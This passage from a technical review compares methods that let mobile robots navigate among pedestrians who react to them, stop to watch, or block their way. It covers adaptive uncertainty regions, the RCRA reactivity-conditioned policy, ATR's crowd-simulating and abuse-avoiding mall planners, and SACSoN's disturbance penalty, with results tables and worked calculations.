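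The region around someone posing for a photo is also smallest at a bad time, just before she steps back towards the robot. GenSafeNav still keeps some distance from her current position, which protects her at low speed, but it has lost the extra margin that her first unexpected movement produced.

A robot could separately track how long someone has stood between it and its goal. This timer would need no forecast, and it would detect a long blockage even after the error signal stops registering it. It would not explain why the person is there, and none of the methods above includes one.

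### The same error can mean opposite things

Forecast error also does not show whether a person is helping or hindering the robot. Suppose the robot's model predicts that two people will walk straight on, but one steps half a metre out of the robot's way and the other steps half a metre into it. Both errors are 0.5 m, so the circle grows by the same amount for each. The ellipse does not distinguish them either, because its formula squares each error, so an error to the left counts the same as an equal error to the right.

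Stopping is ambiguous in the same way. The airport passengers waiting for the cleaning robot and the mall visitors who stopped to watch could stand in identical positions, so the robot needs to estimate how each person responds to it as well as measure surprise.

In both cases, the methods above make the robot leave more room, which can cause the freezing problem. Suppose the two people from the earlier example, with 1.8 m between them, now walk around the robot to look at it. If each person's region starts at 0.2 m and grows by 0.18 m with every miss, three misses per person leave a gap of 0.32 m, about half the robot's width. With a policy that only penalizes entering a region, the robot could still drive through, but the regions would then no longer protect anyone.

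Yao and colleagues' policy rarely froze in simulation, running out of time in at most 0.2% of runs in any setting. But their simulated people keep moving to new goals in an open square, so a robot that waits soon gets a gap, whereas onlookers in a corridor may wait for as long as the robot does.

### When the robot causes the errors

Basic conformal prediction assumes that past and future errors are alike, but a robot can break this assumption by changing its own behavior. A cautious robot that keeps its distance records few close encounters and mostly small errors. If a new policy relies on the small prediction regions computed from these errors to drive closer to people, more of them react and the errors grow.

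The adaptive version's guarantee about the average holds even if the robot's own movements caused the forecasts to miss, because the calculation behind it makes no assumption about why they missed. However, the guarantee covers only the movements the robot actually made. A robot deciding whether to wait or pass on the left needs to know how uncertain each person's response to each option would be, but its record of past errors combines errors from all its movements.

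Li and colleagues describe earlier work that makes the regions depend on the robot's plan by alternating between planning a path and recalibrating the uncertainty around people. This addresses the right problem, but recalibrating requires examples of how people respond to different plans. If those examples come from a simulator in which people only avoid the robot, the regions will still not allow for someone who turns and follows it.

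## Adapting the robot to the people around it

A robot should respond differently to someone who makes room for it and someone who gets in its way. Some methods estimate how each nearby person responds to the robot and adjust its driving during the run. Others choose routes and movements that will attract or disturb fewer people. Most of this work concerns people who want to walk past, and only some planners model people who stop to look.

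### A cautious policy with an adjustable correction

A policy trained among people who ignore the robot takes long detours, even around people who would have stepped aside, while one trained among people who step aside collides with those who don't. In *Learning When to Adapt*, Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) combine the two in one network. Their method, reactivity-conditioned residual adaptation (RCRA), shifts between cautious and cooperative driving depending on who is nearby.

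The cautious part is GenSafeNav, Yao and colleagues' policy, which learned among simulated people who ignore the robot. Santjoko and colleagues freeze its 2.5 million parameters. They then let the robot drive among simulated people who avoid it, and this second round of training adjusts only about 3,500 new parameters, which act as a correction to the frozen ones. During a run, the policy uses

$$\theta_t = \theta_0 + \kappa_t\,\Delta\theta$$

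Here *θ*<sub>0</sub> is the frozen policy, Δ*θ* is the correction, and *κ*<sub>t</sub> is the strength of the correction at time *t*. The robot drives cautiously at a strength of 0, and at 1 it drives the way it learned to drive among cooperative people. The robot can change the strength at every step without retraining.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the correction small. A layer that turns 100 numbers into 100 others has 10,000 weights. The correction for such a layer consists of two lists of 100 numbers, and multiplying each entry of one list by each entry of the other gives a change for every weight. Santjoko and colleagues correct only the layers that relate people to the robot and choose its movements, and leave unchanged the layers that represent how people affect each other.

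### Estimating who reacts

A second network estimates the probability *b* that each person is reactive, based on the last two seconds of movement by the robot and the people around it. It was trained on labels from a simulator where everyone follows ORCA but only reactive people avoid the robot.

The estimator's accuracy fell to 77.27% once its estimates influenced the robot's driving, because the robot then got into situations that the training runs had not covered. Santjoko and colleagues collected new runs with the current policy, added the simulator's labels and retrained the estimator. After three rounds of this, its accuracy was 84.78%.

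An older Bayesian method reached 72.16%. It compares two explanations for each step a person takes: that she is only heading for her goal, or that she is also keeping a safe distance from the robot. The method needs her goal as an input, and a robot in a corridor usually doesn't have that information.

The new estimator was most accurate when everybody reacted (90.4%) and least accurate when people switched between reacting to the robot and ignoring it during the run (77.1%). Each person had a 5% chance of switching at every quarter-second step, so about 30% of the two-second histories contained at least one switch. Some of the other errors may be unavoidable, because someone whose path never comes near the robot walks the same way whether or not they react to it.

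### From two pedestrians to one setting

The policy needs a single strength for the correction, but the people around the robot may differ. RCRA therefore takes a weighted average of the estimates, in which people who are close and ahead of the robot count most:

$$w_i = \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{5}\right)\cos\frac{\psi_i}{2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, b_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *d* is a person's distance from the robot in metres, and *ψ* is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction to that person. Anyone more than 5 m away has a weight of zero.

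Suppose one pedestrian is 1 m straight ahead and probably ignores the robot, while another is 3 m away, 60 degrees to the left, and probably reacts to it.

| Person | Distance | Angle | Weight | Probability of reacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 m | 0° | 0.80 | 0.1 |
| Second | 3 m | 60° | 0.35 | 0.9 |

The strength is (0.80 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.9) / (0.80 + 0.35) = 0.34, so the robot drives fairly cautiously. An ordinary average would give 0.5. If the two people swapped places, the strength would be 0.66.

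Engineers can also bias the result towards safety or speed. Santjoko and colleagues tried two settings. The safer one lowers 0.34 to 0.18, and the faster one raises it to 0.55.

If only one person is within range, her weight cancels out of the formula, so she has the same effect at 4.9 m as at 1 m. A person directly behind the robot has a weight of zero, even if she is following it closely. With nobody in range, the strength is 1, because the robot has no reason to be cautious.

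### Five kinds of crowd

Santjoko and colleagues tested RCRA with 20 simulated people in a 12-metre square. In one crowd nobody reacts to the robot, and in another everybody does. In the mixed crowd, half of the people react, and in the clustered crowd, reactive and non-reactive people occupy different areas. The switching crowd starts out mixed, and then individuals switch at random between reacting and not reacting.

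The table gives the success rate and average path length for 1,250 runs in each crowd. The cautious and cooperative policies are versions of GenSafeNav trained among people who ignore the robot and people who avoid it, respectively. The varied policy was trained in all five crowds but does not estimate who reacts to the robot.

| Crowd | Cautious | Cooperative | Varied | RCRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
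| Nobody reacts | 97.2%, 16.5 m | 59.5%, 11.6 m | 91.9%, 15.1 m | 95.5%, 15.8 m |
| Everybody reacts | 100%, 16.2 m | 99.2%, 10.7 m | 99.5%, 13.9 m | 99.3%, 11.0 m |
| Mixed | 98.6%, 16.6 m | 82.4%, 11.3 m | 96.7%, 14.6 m | 96.1%, 13.6 m |
| Clustered | 97.1%, 15.4 m | 82.9%, 10.8 m | 97.6%, 14.7 m | 94.9%, 13.0 m |
| Switching | 98.9%, 16.4 m | 81.8%, 11.6 m | 97.0%, 14.7 m | 94.5%, 14.1 m |

Averaged over the five crowds, RCRA's paths were 16.7% shorter than the cautious policy's and 7.3% shorter than the varied policy's. Its success rate was 96.05%, compared with 98.35% for the cautious policy and 96.54% for the varied policy. The cooperative policy had the shortest paths, but it failed in about 40% of runs when nobody made room for it.

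RCRA takes shorter paths but hits people more often. In the last three crowds, its paths were about 2.5 m shorter than the cautious policy's, but it hit someone in 4.9% of runs on average, compared with 1.8% for the cautious policy. That is roughly one additional collision for every 80 m saved. A team might accept this for a light, slow robot that only bumps people gently, but not for a heavy one.

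### How much the estimates add

Much of the saving in path length doesn't depend on knowing who reacts. Santjoko and colleagues also ran the policy with the strength fixed at 0.2 for everyone. Averaged over the five crowds, its paths were 14.5 m long, compared with 16.2 m for the cautious policy and 13.5 m for RCRA, so the fixed setting gave nearly two-thirds of RCRA's saving. It succeeded in 97.3% of runs, failing less often than RCRA.

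With the strength fixed at 0.6, the success rate was 92.5% and the paths averaged 12.5 m. Linear interpolation between these two fixed settings gives a success rate of about 95% at RCRA's path length. The estimates therefore seem to add about one percentage point at the same path length, and perfect labels would add about two.

The estimates are more useful when either everyone in the crowd reacts to the robot or nobody does. If everyone reacts, RCRA's paths are 11.0 m long, compared with 14.3 m at the fixed strength of 0.2. If nobody reacts, RCRA succeeds in 95.5% of runs and the fixed setting in 93.8%. A robot that passes through a hurried commuter crowd in the morning and a relaxed one in the afternoon might benefit from the estimates.

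With everything else unchanged, replacing the Bayesian estimates with the more accurate learned ones cut collisions from 6.6% to 4.9% of runs and shortened paths by about half a metre in the three crowds that contain both kinds of people. Santjoko and colleagues also used the same strength to adjust a hand-written planner, which kept up to 0.5 m more clearance when the people nearby were not reacting. Even with correct labels, this planner succeeded in only 81% of runs in the mixed crowd, compared with 97% for the learned policy.

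### Real pedestrians and a real robot

Santjoko and colleagues also tested the estimator on the *PeRoI* tracks recorded around the moving robot. They counted people as reactive if they were labelled as avoiding the robot and as non-reactive if they were labelled neutral. They left out the 18 people who were attracted to the robot (8% of the 226 labelled tracks) because approaching it is different from making room for it.

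The estimator scored 73.0% in balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on reactive people and its accuracy on non-reactive people. The Bayesian method scored 68.8%, and guessing would give 50%. Santjoko and colleagues gave the Bayesian method one advantage by supplying each person's final recorded position as that person's goal.

The lead of 4.2 points is uncertain because the test set is small. It contains 30% of the tracks, which includes only about 18 people who avoided the robot. Classifying one of those people's entire track correctly instead of incorrectly would raise balanced accuracy by nearly 3 points. Santjoko and colleagues also trained the estimator on the other 70% of the tracks, so the result doesn't show that an estimator trained only in simulation works on real pedestrians.

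The real-robot trials used a Clearpath Jackal, a four-wheeled outdoor robot. The researchers gave it the correct label for each pedestrian, so the trials tested the adjustable policy without the estimator. The robot had to reach a point 5 m ahead, past one non-reactive and two reactive pedestrians. In the trials the researchers counted, the pedestrians were virtual and followed ORCA.

RCRA succeeded in all 30 trials, and the cooperative policy succeeded in 23 of 30. RCRA's paths were 26.3% shorter than the cautious policy's, and its trips took 16.2% less time. Santjoko and colleagues repeated the situation with real people as a demonstration, but told them whether to keep walking or yield. They have not yet run the estimator and the policy together on a real robot.

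### A person who approaches has no class

RCRA has only two classes, and neither fits someone who walks up to the robot. The visitor in the mall corridor is reactive in that she stopped because of the robot. But the correction is based on crowds in which reactive people get out of the way, and she stays where she is.

If she is the only person within 5 m and the estimator gives her a 0.9 probability of being reactive, the strength is 0.9 and the robot drives almost as if she were about to step aside. If the estimate is 0.1, the robot treats her as someone who won't make room, which is closer to the truth, but it still has no basis for predicting that she will follow it. The published tests don't show which estimate she would get.

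A ring of spectators makes the problem worse. If the estimator classifies all of them as reactive, the robot drives most assertively when no one intends to leave.

Distinguishing people who want to talk to a robot from the rest seems feasible. *ロボットによる街角の情報環境の構築* (Kanda, 2016), the final report of a Japanese project on robots in shopping malls, describes a classifier trained on 130 tracks of people who did or did not mean to talk to a robot. These appear to be the 63 and 67 tracks in ATR's *Dataset*. People who wanted to talk tended to head for the space slightly in front of the robot, and the classifier recognised their intention with 95.4% accuracy, compared with 80.9% to 86.1% for earlier methods.

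That accuracy would be less impressive where few people approach the robot. Suppose 8% of passers-by approach, as in the Bonn recordings, and the classifier misclassifies 4.6% of those who approach and 4.6% of those who don't. Among 1,000 people, it would correctly flag 76 who approach and wrongly flag 42 who don't, so about a third of its alarms would be false. The classifier was also trained on people who wanted a conversation, and someone who stops 2.4 m away to watch may never head for the space in front of the robot.

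Santjoko and colleagues suggest adding body orientation and gaze to the estimator. Orientation would probably help with onlookers, because a person facing the robot is more likely to be watching it than one facing away. Kanda reports that software using a laser scanner on the robot could estimate the orientation of people up to 8 m away to within about 30 degrees.

The robot would also need a suitable response to a third class. One option is to train a second correction in a simulator that contains onlookers, such as the one by Shiomi and colleagues, and use it when the estimator detects someone approaching. This is the same approach as RCRA, but the second correction would be limited by how realistic the simulated onlookers are.

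### Simulating the crowd before it forms

Some planners already account for onlookers. Kidokoro, Kanda and their colleagues at ATR built robots that simulate the crowd they would attract and use the result to decide where to go. Their first version, in *Will I bother here?*, combines models of how pedestrians move through the mall, how they interact with the robot and how comfortable they feel while walking.

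In the simulation Kanda describes, new pedestrians appear alone or in groups, at places and times based on recordings of the mall. They walk through a series of intermediate goals, avoid other people and stay with any group they belong to. Near the robot, each pedestrian behaves as one of the four types from the 2011 count. The model also includes a probability distribution for how long people stay, which the 2011 rules lacked.

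The simulation then estimates how unpleasant the crowd is for everyone. Kanda's team found in experiments that discomfort grows in proportion to 1/*d*, where *d* is the closest distance between a person and anyone else. Passing someone at 0.5 m is therefore three times as uncomfortable as passing them at 1.5 m. If the robot adds up these values, 30 people squeezing through a narrow passage at 0.5 m count as much as 90 people crossing a hall at 1.5 m, so the robot can choose a busy hall over a quieter passage.

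The robot runs the simulation for several possible movements and picks the one with the best result. This approach can deal with a crowd before there are any forecast errors to detect. The robot also doesn't need to know which passers-by will stop, as long as the simulation predicts roughly how many will.

### Tests in the mall

Kidokoro and colleagues tested their first version on a robot doing "friendly patrolling". Hayashi, Shiomi and colleagues define this task in *Friendly Patrolling* as roaming in a way that encourages people to come and talk. Pedestrians around the robot that planned for crowds reported better walking comfort than those around a robot designed only to be seen by as many people as possible.

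This comparison slightly favors the planner. A robot that seeks the largest audience probably causes more congestion than one travelling to a destination, so a delivery robot might gain less from this kind of planning. However, a delivery robot doesn't need an audience, so it could choose the least disruptive route and lose only time.

*Simulation-Based Behavior Planning to Prevent Congestion of Pedestrians Around a Robot*, by Kidokoro, Kanda and colleagues, describes a later version that uses the same kind of simulation to choose the robot's next step. This version also reduced the robot's effect on pedestrians' comfort in a real shopping mall. These are among the few tests of adaptation in which passers-by were free to stop and watch.

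The planner depends on simulating the right number of onlookers. The team sorted the reactions of 1,115 pedestrians in the mall and found that 31% slowed down or stopped, compared with 56% in the smaller 2011 count. A simulation using the older figure would have predicted nearly twice as many onlookers. This share also changes as people get used to the robot, so someone has to keep measuring it.

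To measure this, Kanda's team covered about 900 square metres of the mall with 49 range sensors, nearly all of them 3D cameras, mounted high up. The team later used a laser scanner on the robot itself, which continuously tracked 97% of people at 3 m and 85% at 10 m. That may be enough for passing people politely, but Kanda notes that finding a place where the robot won't cause congestion requires sensing over 20 m or more.

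### Movements that attract people

The number of people who stop depends on what the robot is doing as well as on its route. Kanda reports that more people stopped around the robot when it was talking than when it was moving. A robot that gives information could therefore hold its conversations in open areas rather than narrow ones.

The way a robot moves past people can also make it look more approachable. Hayashi and colleagues studied people who had worked as security guards and found that three habits helped: moving parallel to pedestrians, slowing down near them and looking at them. They tested the resulting behaviour with 39 participants. In a later field test, more passers-by started talking to a robot that behaved this way than to one that only moved smoothly among them.

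A robot designed to avoid attention could instead keep its speed and gaze steady. But slowing down near people is also an ordinary safety measure, so a cautious robot may attract some of the people who later block its way, particularly if it has a face or a camera that turns towards them. This is an inference from the results for the approachable robot, and a test would need to vary the robot's speed near people while keeping its appearance the same.

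### Escaping before children gather

Kanda writes that children's abuse of the robot became apparent after the team had dealt with congestion. Kanda doesn't claim that dealing with congestion caused the abuse, but a robot that avoids crowds may also spend more time away from adults who would tell children to stop.

*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* describes a planner that combines a statistical model of when abuse happens with a pedestrian simulator, so that the robot can leave before a group of children starts to block or hit it. According to IEEE Spectrum, the predicted risk depends on how long people have been interacting with the robot, how many pedestrians are nearby, and whether they are taller than 1.4 m, which is a rough way to tell adults from children. When the risk is high, the robot heads for a busier area or for taller people.

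The planner reduced the abuse in a real shopping mall and, unlike most of these methods, was tested on the behaviour it was designed to handle. But its solution is specific to children. Moving towards adults makes sense if they will intervene, but it would bring the robot closer to adults who stop to watch and take pictures.

The two planners can also favor different locations. A busy hall may protect the robot from children better than a quiet corner, but the robot may also cause more congestion there. A robot that uses both planners needs some way to weigh a child's kick against the discomfort of twenty people squeezing past.

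Interviews with children suggest why leaving early may work better than asking them to stop. Kanda reports that many children thought the robot was humanlike and would feel pain or stress when they obstructed it, but they did it anyway because it was fun or because other children were doing it. A robot that leaves early gives such children less to play with than one that pleads, because pleading gives them more of the response they enjoy.

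### Changing people's paths as little as possible

A robot does not need to simulate a whole crowd just to avoid disturbing the next person. In *SACSoN*, Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2024) train a policy to keep people walking as they would have if the robot had stopped to give way. They call the difference between a person's actual path and this hypothetical one a counterfactual perturbation.

Their predictor takes a person's recent path together with the robot's past and planned movements. During training, it makes two forecasts for the same person, one for the robot's plan and one for a robot that stays where it is. The policy's penalty is the average squared distance between them over the next eight steps:

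$$J_{\text{disturb}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left\lVert \hat{h}_i^{\text{stop}} - \hat{h}_i^{\text{plan}}\right\rVert^2$$

Suppose the two forecasts agree for the first four steps and then differ by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m, because the person would have to swerve around the moving robot. The squared differences add up to 0.30, so the penalty, averaged over all eight steps, is 0.30 / 8 = 0.0375. Doubling every difference would quadruple the penalty, so the policy learns to avoid large disturbances first. Other terms reward progress towards the goal and penalise collisions and entering personal space, because a robot trained only on this penalty would never move.

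Human-only data can't train such a predictor, so Hirose and colleagues built a robot on a Roomba base and let it drive itself through five office environments in three university buildings. It recorded more than 4,000 interactions with people in 75 hours. During half of the recordings, they rewarded the robot for approaching people so that it would collect more close encounters.

The predictor was more accurate when trained on these recordings than when trained only on simulated people and robots that followed the social force model. Its squared error was 0.0084 with the approach-seeking half of the recordings and 0.0099 with the ordinary half, compared with 0.0147 with the simulated data. These results support recording real encounters and varying the robot's behaviour while recording them.

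### Fewer collisions in office corridors

Hirose and colleagues tested three policies in 15 runs each, over distances of 13 to 38 m. ExAug, the older policy that SACSoN extends, has no terms for disturbance or personal space.

| Policy | Reached its goal | Collisions with people | Collisions with objects | Time in personal space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExAug | 12 of 15 | 20 | 6 | 85 s |
| SACSoN, ordinary recordings | 10 of 15 | 8 | 11 | 85 s |
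| SACSoN, approach-seeking recordings | 15 of 15 | 1 | 2 | 58 s |

The full method did best on every measure, but accommodating people may have slowed it down. Hirose and colleagues report a score that combines success with speed. Dividing this score by the share of successful runs gives 0.74 for ExAug and 0.69 for the full method, so ExAug was about 7% faster when it reached its goal. The comparison is rough because ExAug's failures may have been in the slower, more difficult runs.

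Seventeen people, most of them students, also rated the three policies, and the full method scored highest on all four questions. But the researchers had asked people to walk around the robot in both the runs and the ratings study, and none of the measures in the table shows how much people's paths changed. The results are good evidence that the policy avoids people better, but they only indirectly suggest that it disturbs them less.

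### Measuring disturbance against a parked robot

SACSoN penalizes the robot's policy for the difference between two forecasts of a person's movement, one with the robot moving and one with it stationary. If a visitor would stop to watch the robot in either case, both forecasts show her standing in the corridor. The difference is zero, so the policy receives no penalty even though the robot's presence made her stop.

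Using a parked robot as the baseline could hide almost all of the attraction. In the Bonn recordings, the Go1 attracted about the same share of people whether it was parked or moving, so this comparison would show almost no effect, even though there would have been nothing to approach without a robot.

The objective could even favour staying with an onlooker. If she would stand and watch a stationary robot but follow one that leaves, leaving changes her path and increases the penalty. The reward for reaching the goal should outweigh this penalty in most cases, but the penalty still wrongly discourages the robot from leaving.

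Hirose and colleagues mention that the same idea could compare people's paths near the robot with the paths they would take if it were absent. A predictor trained on human-only recordings could supply the paths without the robot, and one trained on robot encounters could supply the paths with it. Any difference between the sites or cameras would look like a disturbance caused by the robot, so both sets of recordings should come from the same place.

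SACSoN's disturbance term also applies only to the nearest moving person. Once the visitor has stopped, it excludes her and applies to the nearest person still moving, if any. Hirose and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings lack complex scenes with groups. The robot also worked in the same offices for days or weeks, so many of the people there had probably seen it before.

### Requirements and costs

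The methods differ in how much they need to know about people before the robot can use them.

| Method | What it needs | Effect on the robot's progress | Tested with people who stopped to watch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCRA | Labels from a simulator and two seconds of each person's track | Paths 16.7% shorter than the cautious policy's | No |
| Crowd-anticipating planner | Tracking over a wide area and a model of onlookers | Detours around places where a crowd would cause congestion | Yes, in a shopping mall |
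| Abuse-avoidance planner | Tracking, people's heights and a model of abuse | The robot breaks off its route when the risk is high | Yes, with children in a shopping mall |
| SACSoN | Many hours of robot-encounter recordings | Reached every goal, possibly a little more slowly | No |

SACSoN is the easiest to run after training, because its policy works directly from camera images and no longer has to track anyone. RCRA needs reliable tracks throughout, and Santjoko and colleagues warn that its estimator is sensitive to measurement noise. The crowd-anticipating planner needs the most information about the site, but it is the only one of the four that models both ordinary onlookers and the people they inconvenience.

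Planning for crowds helps most when the robot can choose where to be. A patrolling robot can move from a narrow passage to an open hall, but a delivery robot whose destination is at the far end of the passage has to drive through it. The delivery robot therefore also needs a policy for when someone stops in front of it.
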